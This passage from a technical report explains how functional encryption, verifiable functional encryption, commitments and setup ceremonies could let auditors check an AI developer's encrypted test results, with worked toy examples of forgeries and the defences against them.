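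Two more keys, 8 for $(1,1,0,0)$ and 3 for $(1,0,0,0)$, expose the whole master secret key, since subtracting neighbouring keys in the chain recovers $s = (3, 5, 2, 9)$. Any four keys expose it if their weights are linearly independent, meaning that none of the four lists is a combination of the others, because the auditors then have four equations for four unknowns. Abdalla and colleagues point out that this is not a defect of their construction, since four independent totals determine four results in any scheme that reveals totals.

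Counting keys is not enough to prevent this. With the weights $(1, 2, 4, 8)$, a single key decrypts the example to $1 + 4 + 8 = 13$ in a real group, and the binary digits of 13 give all four results. The final search limits how many results one key can expose, but a laptop using a standard shortcut can search $2^{40}$ values, so one such key exposes 40 results and seven keys cover the whole hazardous-request suite. The authority has to examine the weights in every request together with all the keys it has already issued to anyone.

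### What each class of function costs

Linear functions now take little computation. In *Enhancing Noisy Functional Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Scheu-Hachtel and Zalonis (2025) timed their scheme, DyNo, against an earlier one, RIPFE, for a single data owner on an ordinary server. Both schemes add random noise to the answer, which the last part of this section explains.

| Scheme | Values in the record | Encryption | Function key | Decryption |
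|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPFE | 10,000 | 24 seconds | 18 milliseconds | 1.5 seconds |
| DyNo | 10,000 | 4 milliseconds | 3 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| RIPFE | 1 million | 41 minutes | 2.2 seconds | 33 seconds |
| DyNo | 1 million | 0.3 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

DyNo is so fast partly because it does not use public-key encryption. Each data owner instead needs a secret encryption key from the authority. With either scheme, a record of 1,024 results would take at most a few seconds.

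Quadratic functions, which add up products of two encrypted values, are also practical but slower, because the schemes need pairings. An auditor could use one to count the items a model passed in both runs of a test, since the product $x_i x'_i$ is 1 only if both results are passes.

Linear schemes can compute some nonlinear functions if the data owner prepares the input. To train a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, Scheu-Hachtel and Zalonis replaced its curve with a cubic polynomial and had each person encrypt the necessary products of their own data in advance. With 11 attributes per person, this came to 1,377 encrypted values. Training on 16,427 people for 50 rounds took 42 minutes and 197 megabytes of communication.

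Agrawal and Wu explain in *Functional Encryption: Deterministic to Randomized Functions from Simple Assumptions* that ordinary public-key encryption is enough for functions of any shape if the number of keys has a fixed limit. The one-key version shows where the limit comes from. It uses a garbled circuit, which is a scrambled circuit that someone with one secret label for each input bit can run once, learning only the output. For the 11-bit descriptions of threshold properties used earlier, the authority makes 22 ordinary key pairs, one for each possible value of each bit. The function key for "suite 1, at least 244" consists of the 11 secret keys that match its bits. The developer builds a comparison circuit with the four pass counts built in, garbles it, and encrypts each of the 22 labels under the corresponding public key. The auditor can then decrypt the 11 labels that match the function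 key and run the circuit on that one question.

A second key breaks the single-key scheme. In binary, 244 ends in 100 and 243 ends in 011, so an auditor with keys for both thresholds has both labels for each of the last three bits and can test every threshold from 240 to 247. Other schemes remain secure with more keys, but their ciphertexts grow with the number of keys allowed. An audit of one agreed property needs only one key, and a comparison circuit of this size is tiny, so the single-key scheme is a realistic option for checking the threshold.

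Agrawal and Wu consider a different kind of audit, in which a government agency gives auditors a key that decrypts only a few randomly chosen records from a bank's encrypted database. Neither the bank nor the auditors can choose which records are revealed. An AI auditor could sample test transcripts in the same way, but the scheme must also stop the developer from constructing ciphertexts that bias the sample.

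Unlimited keys for arbitrary functions require tools about as strong as indistinguishability obfuscation. In *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, Jain, Lin and Sahai describe this as a compiler that makes any two equivalent programs of the same size and running time impossible to tell apart. The function key is then, roughly, a scrambled program that uses a built-in decryption key to decrypt the record internally and outputs only $f(x)$.

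Obfuscation is still extremely slow. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a circuit with a 4-bit input can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte program. PSE's *Machina iO* lists obfuscation at 64 bits and above as a 2026 goal for the Ethereum Foundation team behind that benchmark. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) speeds up the step from functional encryption to obfuscation so much that it estimates the step takes less than $10^{-31}$ percent of the running time. Decryption in the underlying functional encryption scheme takes nearly all the rest, so it is now the bottleneck.

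### Why nobody can do this with a language model's weights

In principle, the developer could encrypt the weights instead of the results, and the function key could run the model on a test and reveal the score. A linear key could not do this, because every layer of a language model includes nonlinear steps. It could, for example, compare the weights with those of a public model to help show whether one model derives from the other. Linear schemes can handle the amount of data. At the rates in the table, encrypting a billion weights would take DyNo about five minutes and RIPFE about four weeks.

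Hong, Kim and colleagues, in *Fully Encrypted Machine Learning Protocol using Functional Encryption*, explain that the function key usually computes only a neural network's first layer on encrypted data, and the remaining layers run in the clear. An attacker can then partly reconstruct the input from the exposed values. To prevent this, they use function keys whose output is a new ciphertext, so a second key can continue where the first one stopped. Random masks protect the values between layers, and only the last key reveals a result. They tested this on a two-layer network with two small standard datasets, on iris flowers and breast cancer. Running time is a significant drawback even at this scale, because the method relies on exponentiations that take about a million times as long as a multiplication.

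The single-key method does not scale either. A common way of garbling uses 32 bytes for each AND gate, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes very roughly 100 such gates. A model with a billion parameters does about a billion multiplications per token, so it would need a garbled circuit of around 3 terabytes for every token it reads or writes. A test of 1,024 items could easily involve half a million tokens.

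### What the auditor gains over a functional commitment

With a functional commitment, the auditor needs the developer for every answer, and the developer may stall, lose the private data behind the commitment, or go out of business. In *Publicly Auditable Functional Encryption*, Koutsos and Papadopoulos raise the same objection to zero-knowledge proofs. The data owner may be unavailable or unwilling to produce a proof, and proofs made in advance cover only the policies that existed at the time. With functional encryption, an auditor who has kept the ciphertext needs only a new key from the authority. This could be useful after an accident, when investigators want a figure nobody thought to request during the audit and the developer has strong reasons not to help.

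The ciphertext in Abdalla and colleagues' scheme can also serve as a commitment. The value $c_0$ fixes $r$, and then each $c_i$ fixes $x_i$, so the developer cannot change the record after handing over the ciphertext. As with the linear commitments, though, the scheme does not force the entries to be bits.

A function key may reveal more to the auditor than the developer intended, because it normally works on every ciphertext under the same public key, including later ones. If the developer encrypts the results of an unreleased model next month, an auditor who obtains the ciphertext can read the pass count without asking. The auditor also cannot publish the key to let the public check the result, because everyone could then read that count in every ciphertext. Using a separate setup for each audit limits the damage but creates more master secret keys to protect.

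If a commitment is hiding, someone who steals its trapdoor can forge openings but cannot read the committed contents. Someone who steals the master secret key can read every record encrypted under it, including old ones, and no later repair can make those records secret again. A large quantum computer could also break the elliptic-curve scheme, so an attacker can store the ciphertexts now and read them if such a machine is ever built. A perfectly hiding commitment would still keep its contents secret.

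### Three possible holders of the master secret key

If the developer holds the master secret key, nobody outside the company can read the record. The developer already knows the results, so the key gives it no new information. But the developer also decides which function keys exist, so investigators who want a new figure after an accident must ask the company for it. The developer would also make both the ciphertexts and the keys, which gives it more ways to cheat than making the ciphertexts alone. A functional commitment would give an auditor most of what this arrangement does, with less risk of a leak.

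If a regulator holds the master key, the developer can no longer control which new questions are asked, as investigators would want. But the regulator can read every test result it receives, including the list of failed items. It could also issue itself any function key without leaving a trace, whereas a public board of opening keys at least shows what people have asked. If several companies use the same public key, one break-in at the regulator exposes all of their results. A developer might reasonably wonder why it should not just hand over the record, since encryption now protects the record only from the auditors. This arrangement makes sense where the law already entitles the regulator to see the results and the developer is worried about outside contractors.

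An independent body, such as a standards institute, seems a better holder of the master secret key, provided it never receives the ciphertexts. The developer sends the ciphertext privately to the auditor and publishes only its hash. The body then has nothing to decrypt, and the auditor can use its one function key to learn only the agreed property. Reading the whole record would require the two to collude or a thief to steal from both. The body also has little daily work, since computing a function key for a pass count takes a single sum. For a one-off audit, it could issue the agreed key and then destroy the master secret key.

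Until then, the body remains an attractive target. *Homomorphic Functional Encryption* (Nuoskala, Abdinasibfar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the body hold the master secret key only in encrypted form and compute function keys without decrypting it. Several organisations could also share the job, as in *Flexible Threshold Multi-client Functional Encryption for Inner Product in Federated Learning* (2025), where decryption requires partial keys from a minimum number of parties.

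### Adding noise and keeping a budget

An authority can refuse suspicious requests only if it notices them. Noisy functional encryption instead adds a small error to every answer, so that the difference between two totals no longer reveals an individual result. Scheu-Hachtel and Zalonis designed one such scheme, DyNo, for medical research. Patients encrypt their data once, analysts request function keys, and an authority such as an ethics committee issues the keys without receiving the data or learning the results.

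The arithmetic is simpler than in the scheme of Abdalla and colleagues. To encrypt, the data owner adds a secret mask $\zeta_i$ to each value, modulo a large number $q$:

$$c_i = x_i + \zeta_i.$$

For the weights $y$, the authority draws a random noise value $\nu$ and issues the key $z = \langle \zeta, y \rangle - \nu$. The analyst then computes

$$\langle c, y \rangle - z = \langle x, y \rangle + \nu.$$

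Suppose the masks for the four results $(1, 0, 1, 1)$ are 17, 60, 5 and 88, which add up to 170. The ciphertext is $(18, 60, 6, 89)$, which adds up to 173. If the authority draws the noise value 2, it issues the key 168, and the analyst gets 5 instead of 3. The analyst cannot tell how much of the 5 is noise.

The data owner and the authority both derive the masks from the owner's encryption key and a label, such as the name of a study or a model version. A function key works only on ciphertexts with the same label, so a key for this month's model reveals nothing about next month's. But the owner must encrypt only once per label. If the owner corrected its record and encrypted it again under the same label, anyone with both ciphertexts could subtract one from the other, which would cancel the masks, and see exactly which results had changed.

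The authority chooses the noise to satisfy differential privacy. Changing one entry of the record may multiply the probability of any set of answers by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. Smaller values mean more privacy and more noise. The values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ add up over successive keys, so the authority keeps running totals and issues no more keys once it reaches an agreed budget. Without the budget, an analyst could request the same count many times and average the noise away. These protections depend on the authority drawing the noise honestly and keeping correct totals, and the authority could read any ciphertext it obtained.

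Adding noise works better for medical statistics than for a pass mark. One item changes the pass count by at most 1, so normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2.6 gives $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$. After rounding to whole numbers, a model with 241 passes would appear to reach the pass mark of 244 about one time in six, and a model with 244 would appear to fall short about two times in five. The auditor could instead require a noisy count of at least 249. A model with 243 passes would then be accepted less than 2% of the time, but a model with 250 would be rejected more than a quarter of the time.

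## Auditing when the developer or the authority may cheat

The security game for functional encryption models a party that decrypts and tries to learn too much, and it assumes that the public key, function keys and ciphertexts were generated honestly. *Verifiable Functional Encryption* (Badrinarayanan, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) argues that an audit also needs protection against whoever creates the keys and ciphertexts. In its example, a bank keeps encrypted databases of the transactions at its branches, and an auditor has to certify that the bank complies with financial rules such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. To protect its customers, the bank releases a key that decrypts only certain logs. The audit is meant to remove the need to trust the bank, but the bank ran the setup, encrypted the data and made the key, and the usual definitions provide no guarantee if it did any of this dishonestly.

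An AI developer that holds its own master secret key is in the same position as the bank.

### Forging a pass count with a false key

The four-item example from the previous section shows how little the developer has to change. The record $(1, 0, 1, 1)$ has three passes, the ciphertext is $c_0 = 16$ with $(4, 6, 6, 16)$, and the honest function key for the total is 8. The developer knows the random number $r = 4$ that it used to encrypt. To add one pass to the result, it subtracts $1/r$ from the key. Modulo 11, $1/4$ is 3, so the false key is 5. The auditor then computes

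$$\frac{4 \cdot 6 \cdot 6 \cdot 16}{16^5} = \frac{4}{6} = 16 = 2^4 \pmod{23}$$

and concludes that the model passed all four items.

In this scheme the auditor can catch the forgery. The public key is $(8, 9, 4, 6)$, whose product is 3 modulo 23, so an honest key $sk$ for the total must satisfy $2^{sk} = 3$ modulo 23. The key 8 passes this test, but the forged key 5 fails because $2^5$ is 9. A strange ciphertext cannot do much harm once the key has passed, because the ciphertext commits the developer to one list of numbers and every key that passes returns the correct sum of that list, modulo the group's order.

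The last step, where the auditor searches for a small exponent, still has a gap. *Consistency for Functional Encryption* (Badertscher, Kiayias and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that exploits it. A developer could encrypt a list in which one entry for the second suite is a trillion. The key for the hazardous-request suite still returns 250, but the search for the second suite's total finds nothing. The two results conflict over whether the ciphertext is valid, and no permitted record explains both. The paper's remedy is to accept "out of range" as a valid result about the encrypted list, so that it casts no doubt on the key. An auditor who knows that honest totals never exceed 256 can then treat that result as evidence against the developer.

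Many schemes have no such easy test. In DyNo, the noisy scheme from the previous section, the authority subtracts secret noise from each key. If the ciphertext adds up to 173, the authority can produce any answer $k$ it chooses by issuing the key $173 - k$, and the analyst cannot tell this forged key from an honest one with unlucky noise. Scheu-Hachtel and Zalonis therefore require the authority to make its keys honestly.

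### One record behind every answer

Verifiable functional encryption adds two public tests to the four usual algorithms. VerifyCT examines a ciphertext, and VerifyK examines a function key together with the function it is supposed to compute. For every public key, however somebody made it, and every ciphertext $ct$, there must be a record $m$ such that for all functions $f$ and all keys $sk$,

$$\text{if } ct \text{ and } sk \text{ both pass, then } \mathrm{Dec}(f, sk, ct) = f(m).$$

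Because $m$ comes before $f$, a developer cannot use one record for questions about hazardous requests and another for other questions. This rules out the contradictory proofs that a dishonest developer could make in the opening-key scheme.

The guarantee allows no exceptions, not even very unlikely ones. If decryption fails for one choice of random numbers in a trillion trillion, honest users will never notice, but a dishonest authority can go looking for that choice. Soroush, Iovino and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiable Inner Product Encryption Scheme*, show how this goes wrong in predicate encryption, where a key should open a message $M$ only if the inner product of two lists is zero. In most schemes based on pairings, decryption returns

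$$M \cdot \rho^{\langle x, v\rangle},$$

where $\rho$ depends on random numbers from both the encryption and the key. This is normally gibberish unless $\langle x, v \rangle = 0$. If $\rho = 1$, however, the key opens the message whatever the lists contain. An encryptor and an authority who collude can arrange for $\rho = 1$ and then prove, truthfully, that they followed the algorithms. Soroush and colleagues prevent this by encrypting each message twice, with random numbers chosen so that the two decryptions can never agree on a wrong message.

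### Why ordinary zero-knowledge proofs fail

One way to get the two tests is to attach a zero-knowledge proof to every ciphertext and every key, showing that its maker followed the rules. The standard one-message proofs, however, require an honest party to generate a public value called the common reference string. The usual argument that these proofs reveal nothing is that someone who had planted a trapdoor in the string could produce convincing proofs without knowing the secret. In functional encryption, the authority would publish the string along with the public key. A dishonest authority could therefore plant the trapdoor and produce a convincing proof that a false key is honest.

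Better engineering will not remove the conflict. *On Subversion-Resistant SNARKs* (Abdolmaleki, Lipmaa and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2016 proof by Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro that no such system can be zero-knowledge and also stay sound when an attacker has chosen the string.

In practice, a hash function can avoid this problem, since the authority doesn't control how SHA-256 works. The security proof must then treat the hash function's outputs as perfectly random. *VFEFL* (2025) makes this assumption in a scheme for federated learning, in which many data owners train one model together. Each owner proves that its ciphertext and its share of the function key are correct, and everyone can see who sent a bad share. An auditor who already relies on such proofs elsewhere has little reason to reject them here.

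To get a guarantee without that assumption, Badrinarayanan and colleagues used witness-indistinguishable proofs. These need no reference string, and nobody can use them to prove a false statement, however much computing power they have. But the proofs hide which secret the prover used only when several secrets would each make the statement true, and may reveal the secret if there is only one. An honest ciphertext contains only one record, so the designer must add other ways to make the statement true, and each of these also gives the prover a chance to cheat.

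### The mismatch problem and its solution

The natural way to create alternatives is to run two copies of an ordinary scheme, but proving that at least one copy is correct is not enough, because the encryptor and the authority make separate proofs. The encryptor can send a good ciphertext only in the first copy, while the authority issues a good key only in the second. Both proofs are then true, but neither copy has both a good ciphertext and a good key. Badrinarayanan and colleagues call this the mismatch problem.

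With plain commitments, a developer can cheat even if it must commit to three copies of its record and prove that each claim holds for at least two of them. Suppose the developer commits to three different records, A, B and C. Record A reaches the threshold in suites 1 and 3, B in suites 1 and 2, and C in suites 2 and 3. The developer can then prove that the model reached the threshold in all three suites, although no single record shows this. Requiring two of the three records to be identical would prevent this, but then nobody knows how to prove that the scheme hides the record. The usual security proof replaces one record with another, one copy at a time, and with three copies there would be no step at which the proof could switch the majority from the old record to the new one.

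The solution starts from five copies and adds what the paper calls locked trapdoors. Only the secret-key version needs the fifth copy, so four are enough for public-key schemes. The public key contains four ordinary public keys and two commitments. If the key is generated honestly, the first commitment, $Z$, contains only zeros, and the second, the lock, contains a 1.

1. A ciphertext consists of four encryptions and a proof that one of two things is true. Either all four contain the same record, or two of them do, $Z$ is a commitment to exactly these four encryptions, and the lock contains 0.
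2. A function key consists of four ordinary keys and a proof with two alternatives of its own. Either all four are honest keys for $f$ and the lock contains 1, or three are honest and the encryptions inside $Z$ all decrypt to the same value under the four keys.
3. The auditor checks both proofs, decrypts all four copies, and accepts a value on which at least three agree.

Honest parties always use the first alternative. If the encryptor does so, at least three copies have a good key for a good encryption, so the majority is right. If the encryptor uses the second alternative, the lock contains 0, so the key must also use its second alternative. Two good encryptions and three good keys among four copies must overlap in at least one copy. That copy gives $f(m)$, and so do the others, because all four agree. The privacy proof relies on the second alternatives to replace one record with another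 in a chain of 16 hypothetical experiments.

### The limit on privacy

Under the strong definition of privacy mentioned in the previous section, anyone who knows only $f(x)$ could simulate everything the auditor sees. Badrinarayanan and colleagues prove that a verifiable scheme for general functions cannot satisfy this definition, even with a single ciphertext and a single key. Suppose such a scheme existed, and a prover knew the solution to a hard puzzle. The prover could run Setup, encrypt the solution, make a key for the function "does this solve the puzzle?", and send everything except the master secret key in one message. If the tests pass and the answer is yes, a solution exists.

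Under the strong definition, some efficient program that does not know the solution could produce messages that look like real ones. If a puzzle has a solution, the program's messages would have to pass the tests, because otherwise they could be told apart from real ones. If the puzzle has no solution, they could never pass with the answer yes, because verifiability allows no exceptions. Running the program and checking its messages would therefore quickly separate solvable puzzles from unsolvable ones, which cryptographers believe is impossible for hard puzzles in general.

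The weaker notion, based on the game with two records, is still achievable. When the answer is a pass count, it keeps the list of failed items hidden. It gives no guarantee when nobody can feasibly find a second record with the same answer, as when the answer is a cryptographic hash of the record.

Suzuki, Emura and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Functional Encryption using Intel SGX*, recover the strong definition by assuming an honest setup and decrypting inside attested hardware. With a cryptographic hash as the test function, encrypting, checking a ciphertext and decrypting each took about an eighth of a second or less. This approach may suit an audit with an independent authority, but not one where the developer acts as the authority, because the auditor would doubt that the setup was honest.

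### A functional commitment without a trusted party

Any verifiable scheme also gives a functional commitment, and the developer can safely run the setup itself. To commit, the developer generates a new public key, encrypts the record, and publishes the key and the ciphertext. To open the commitment to $f(x)$, it publishes the function key for $f$. The auditor then runs the two tests and decrypts. Each commitment has its own setup, so the function key works only for that commitment. The developer can therefore publish it, which lets the public check the result too.

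Soroush and colleagues work this out for polynomials, and the same method handles a pass count. The developer encrypts a fixed message under the list $(x_1, \dots, x_{1024}, 1)$. To show that the hazardous-request suite has $y$ passes, it makes a key for $(a_1, \dots, a_{1024}, -y)$, where $a$ is the list of 256 ones followed by zeros. The inner product is

$$\langle a, x\rangle - y,$$

so the key opens the message exactly when the claimed count is correct. The auditor should also ask for a key for the list $(0, \dots, 0, 1)$ and make sure that it fails to open the message. Otherwise the developer could put 0 in the last place and choose entries for the suite that add up to 0, such as 1 and $-1$ with zeros elsewhere. Every claimed count would then appear correct.

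In the scheme of Libert, Ramanna and Yung, whoever keeps the trapdoor from setup can open a commitment to false values. In Soroush and colleagues' scheme, nobody can do this, even with a trapdoor or unlimited computing power. Its secrecy is weaker, however, because no commitment can be both perfectly binding and perfectly hiding. That secrecy depends on an assumption about pairings, so a future quantum computer could expose the record.

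The general conversion also works for schemes that allow a fixed number of keys. In principle, these include a perfectly correct version of the garbled-circuit scheme for a single threshold. But the proofs would have to cover four garbled circuits and their encryption, which is much more complicated than proving the threshold from a salted hash.

### Checking an answer without the function key

Sometimes the party that wants assurance should not have the function key. An insurer that held the key for the pass count could also use it on models it does not insure. A testing laboratory could hold the key and report the counts, but then the insurer would need a way to check the laboratory. Koutsos and Papadopoulos designed publicly auditable functional encryption for this situation, where the auditor (here the insurer) is separate from the key holder (the laboratory).

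The authority also publishes a function public key for each function key. This public key is a perfectly binding and computationally hiding commitment to the function key. When the key holder reports an answer $y$, it attaches a proof that the committed key decrypts the ciphertext to $y$. The auditor checks the proof without ever seeing the key.

For weighted sums, the proof can take very little computation. Koutsos and Papadopoulos use a scheme with two secret numbers per item, but the idea also works in the four-item example, where the secret key is 8 and the public key is $2^8 = 3$. To decrypt, the key holder needs the combined mask $16^8 = 12$. It gives this mask to the auditor and proves that the same secret exponent turns 2 into 3 and 16 into 12.

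1. The key holder picks a random number, say 5, and sends $2^5 = 9$ and $16^5 = 6$.
2. The auditor replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The key holder sends $5 + 3 \cdot 8 = 29$, or 7 modulo 11.
4. The auditor checks that $2^7 = 9 \cdot 3^3$ and $16^7 = 6 \cdot 12^3$ modulo 23. Both hold, with values 13 and 18.

The auditor then divides 4 by 12 to get $8 = 2^3$, which confirms three passes. A key holder could get a false mask accepted only by guessing the challenge, and a real group has about $2^{256}$ possible challenges. Hashing the first message to get the challenge makes the proof non-interactive. The mask reveals nothing beyond the count, because anyone who knows the count can calculate the mask from the ciphertext. This version takes little computation but protects only against a dishonest key holder.

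### True answers and merely consistent ones

Checking an answer can give an auditor one of two guarantees. The stronger is that the answer is $f$ of the record the encryptor encrypted. The weaker is that some record exists that would give the same answers. The auditor can have the stronger guarantee only if the encryptor is honest, because a dishonest encryptor can build a ciphertext that did not come from any record.

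In an AI audit, the encryptor is usually the developer. Badertscher and colleagues distinguish three cases for an auditor who holds the function key. Input consistency covers a dishonest encryptor, setup consistency covers a dishonest authority, and strong input consistency covers the case where both are dishonest. Koutsos and Papadopoulos distinguish the same cases for an auditor without the key, and in each of them the key holder may also be dishonest.

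| Who may cheat | What a checked answer is | Auditor holds the function key | Auditor does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither developer nor authority | True | Ordinary correctness, 1 copy | 1 copy |
| Developer | Consistent with some record | Input consistency, 1 copy | 1 copy |
| Authority | True | Setup consistency, 3 copies | 4 copies |
| Developer and authority | Consistent with some record | Strong input consistency, 4 copies | 4 copies |

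In the general constructions, the copies are parallel runs of an ordinary scheme. If the authority is honest, one copy is enough, with a proof from each party that might cheat. When the authority may cheat and the developer is honest, Koutsos and Papadopoulos require proofs that at least three of the four keys were generated honestly and at least two of the four decryptions were performed honestly. At least one copy must therefore meet both conditions, and that copy gives the true answer. If everyone may cheat, their privacy proof covers only data that the developer encrypted before the authority issued any keys. This suits a single audit of finished results better than a stream of new models under one public key.

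A scheme that withstands a dishonest developer and authority together may still fail against a dishonest authority alone. For example, a verifiable scheme's public key could have an optional field that is empty in every honest setup. If the field contains a record, Encrypt uses that record in place of the developer's. A dishonest authority could fill the field with a record of 240 passes. An honest developer with 250 passes would then produce a ciphertext that passes every test and returns 240 under every valid key. The answers would all be consistent with a single record, but the developer would never have seen it. Setup consistency rules out this attack, while verifiable functional encryption by itself does not. Setup consistency also protects an honest developer from being framed when the authority sends different public keys to the developer and the auditor.

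A corrupted public key can leak data by making encryption fail for some records. Badertscher and colleagues describe a key that causes an error whenever the record's first bit is 0. The authority would then learn the first test result from whether the developer could encrypt the record. They also require universal encryption, which means that a public key must work for every permitted record or for none.

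Consistency alone gives the auditor little assurance if there is only one question. Some possible records have at least 244 passes and others have fewer, so either answer to the threshold question is consistent with some record. Verifiability still prevents the developer from proving both answers about the same ciphertext. Consistency is more useful if the auditor chooses several overlapping questions after receiving the ciphertext. For instance, if the hazardous-request suite has 250 passes, the counts for its two halves must add up to 250. But a developer who invents a complete record before encrypting can still answer every question consistently.

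To get a true answer, the auditor needs someone other than the developer to encrypt the results. An outside laboratory that runs the tests or attested hardware that encrypts each result as the test produces it could do this. A dishonest authority could not then falsify the count, provided that the scheme is setup consistent or, for an auditor without the key, meets the equivalent condition in Koutsos and Papadopoulos.

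## What the authority must be trusted to do

Even when an outside laboratory encrypts the test results, the developer and auditor usually rely on an authority for the scheme's parameters or keys. A salted hash needs no authority, while functional encryption needs one to guard a dangerous master key for as long as anyone might want a new key.

### Five duties and their failures

The commitment rows below assume a hiding scheme. For opening keys, that means adding the protections that the published version lacks.

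| Scheme | Generate parameters honestly | Destroy or guard the trapdoor | Issue keys only for agreed functions | Refrain from reading the data | Stay available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | No authority | No trapdoor | No keys | Nothing to read | No |
| Commitment with one-time setup | Yes | Destroy | No keys | Cannot read it | Only during setup |
| Online opening keys | Yes | Guard | Yes, and only one key per function | Cannot read it | Yes, until it has published every key |
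| Functional encryption | Yes | Guard | Yes | Yes | Yes, for new questions |
| Verifiable functional encryption | For secrecy; public tests check consistency | Guard | Yes | Yes | Yes, for new questions |
| **Whom a failure harms** | Auditor; with encryption, also the developer | Auditor with commitments, developer with encryption | Mostly the developer | Developer | Both |

In the commitment schemes, a dishonest authority mostly harms the auditor. If the authority keeps the trapdoor, or a thief copies it, a developer with 240 passes can use it to prove 250 without the auditor noticing. The developer's record stays secret, except in one case that the developer can check for. The hiding version of Kate and colleagues' scheme blinds the record with a second public element $h$, which has no effect if the authority sets $h$ to 1.

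With functional encryption, a leaked master secret key harms the developer because it can decrypt every ciphertext. A dishonest authority can also harm the auditor by issuing a false function key. The tests in verifiable functional encryption catch false keys, but they do not stop the authority from making a valid key for the function $f(x) = x$ and reading the whole record.

For opening keys, the third duty protects the auditor too, because two different keys for the same function let anyone forge answers for that function, as explained earlier.

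The date of a theft also matters. If a thief copies a commitment scheme's trapdoor in June, auditors can still rely on proofs that an outside service time-stamped before June, provided they know when the theft took place. But a master secret key stolen in June opens ciphertexts from every earlier year.

If the authority stops working, a developer with a good model cannot prove a new property, and investigators cannot ask a new question after an accident. The authority might also selectively refuse or delay requests, which the cryptography would not reveal. For example, it could answer one company within a day and its competitor after six months.

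Destroying the trapdoor is the hardest duty to check. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, agreements between a US committee on foreign investment and companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. One organisation's promise to delete a number is not verifiable, because nobody can prove that no copy exists.

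### Setup ceremonies

The scheme of Kate and colleagues needs a list $g^{\alpha}, g^{\alpha^2}, \dots$ for a number $\alpha$ that nobody knows. A setup ceremony starts from $\alpha = 1$ and divides the job of creating the list among many people, so that $\alpha$ stays secret if at least one of them deletes their secret contribution.

1. The first participant picks a secret random number $s$ and raises the first element of the list to the power $s$, the second to $s^2$, and so on. This changes $\alpha$ to $s\alpha$.
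2. The participant publishes the new list and $g^s$, then deletes $s$.
3. Anyone can check that the new list builds on the old one. If $P$ was the old first element and $P'$ is the new one, then $e(P', g) = e(P, g^s)$ must hold, where $e$ is the pairing. Similar checks confirm that the later elements contain successive powers of the same number.
4. The next participant does the same with a new secret.

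At the end, $\alpha$ is the product of all the secrets. In the toy group from earlier, with $g = 2$ modulo 23, three participants with the secrets 3, 5 and 6 would change the first element from 2 to 8, then 16, then 4. Here $\alpha$ is 90, or 2 modulo 11. In a real group, somebody who knew only two of the three secrets could not work out $\alpha$. Without the check in step 3, the last participant could discard everyone else's work and publish a list made from a number they chose themselves.

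The blockchain Ethereum uses these commitments, and its 2023 ceremony was the largest of its kind at the time. According to the Ethereum Foundation (2024), it ran for 208 days and received 141,416 contributions. Fewer independent people took part, since many contributions came from linked accounts controlled by one person. Duplicates do no harm as long as at least one contributor was honest. To make that more believable, 14 contributions used unusual sources of randomness, including a satellite, a marble machine and a chemical explosion. Some participants used offline computers and destroyed them afterwards.

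A coordinator can still turn people away. *Powers-of-Tau to the People* (2022) removes this power by running the ceremony on a blockchain, where anybody who pays the transaction fee can contribute. Its protocols also need only one honest participant.

An AI audit may not need its own setup ceremony. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues can reuse the output of a continuing ceremony with more than 75 participants, and the same parameters work for every audit function. The hiding scheme of Kate and colleagues is less convenient because it also needs powers of $h$, which Ethereum's ceremony did not produce.

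For an auditor, who participates matters more than how many do. Seventy-five strangers might all be dishonest, though this is hard to believe. An auditor who contributes, deletes their own secret and checks the final transcript does not have to trust any of the other participants.

A flawed setup procedure can let people prove false statements even if every participant honestly deletes their secret. The Electric Coin Company, which developed the digital currency Zcash, discovered that the published setup algorithm for its first proof system mistakenly produced extra elements. Anyone who had them could prove false statements and create counterfeit money. Until it had moved to a new system, the company kept the setup ceremony's transcript from public view and claimed to have deleted it by accident. It found no sign of counterfeiting in the total amount of money.

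Ceremonies alone also cannot produce opening keys or function keys, because making these keys requires somebody to use the secret, and a ceremony generates parameters whose secret nobody knows.

### Parameters from public randomness

Other schemes need only random parameters, with no trapdoor. Anyone can produce these by hashing an agreed phrase followed by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check them. De Castro and Peikert's functional commitment uses this method, which cryptographers call public-coin setup. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also offer a version of their system that uses inner-product arguments, a type of proof that needs no trusted setup.

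The overhead is modest for a small record. In an inner-product argument, the prover repeatedly folds a list to half its length and sends two group elements each time. For 1,024 results, this takes ten rounds and produces a proof of about 700 bytes, compared with less than 100 bytes for an opening in the scheme of Kate and colleagues. The auditor's work also grows with the length of the list.

Trusting the parameters still requires assuming that the hash function's outputs are as good as random numbers for this purpose, and that nobody tried millions of phrases in search of weak parameters. The parties can prevent such a search by agreeing to use a public random value that does not exist yet, such as the hash of a future block on a blockchain.

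The software must also be correct. Orchard, a later part of Zcash, needs no trusted setup, yet *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* describes a flaw that allowed counterfeiting from May 2022 until an emergency fix on 1 June 2026. Nobody can tell from the cryptography alone whether anyone exploited the flaw, because the system hides the transactions that would show it. Similarly, if someone found a flaw in the software used to prove claims about secret test results, the auditor could not tell which old proofs were false without asking developers to open their records.

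### Splitting the master secret key

Functional encryption needs a master secret, but several authorities can each hold part of it. The inner-product scheme of Abdalla and colleagues makes this especially easy because a function key is a weighted sum of master secrets. Each authority picks its own list of secrets and publishes a public key. The developer multiplies the public keys entry by entry and encrypts as usual. The auditor adds up partial keys from all the authorities to get a function key.

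In the four-item example, the master secret key was $(3, 5, 2, 9)$ and the function key for the total was 8. Three authorities could arrive at the same numbers modulo 11 as follows.

| Authority | Its secrets | Its partial key for the total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 10, 6 | 10 |
| B | 7, 0, 8, 2 | 6 |
| C | 6, 1, 6, 1 | 3 |
| Sum modulo 11 | 3, 5, 2, 9 | 8 |

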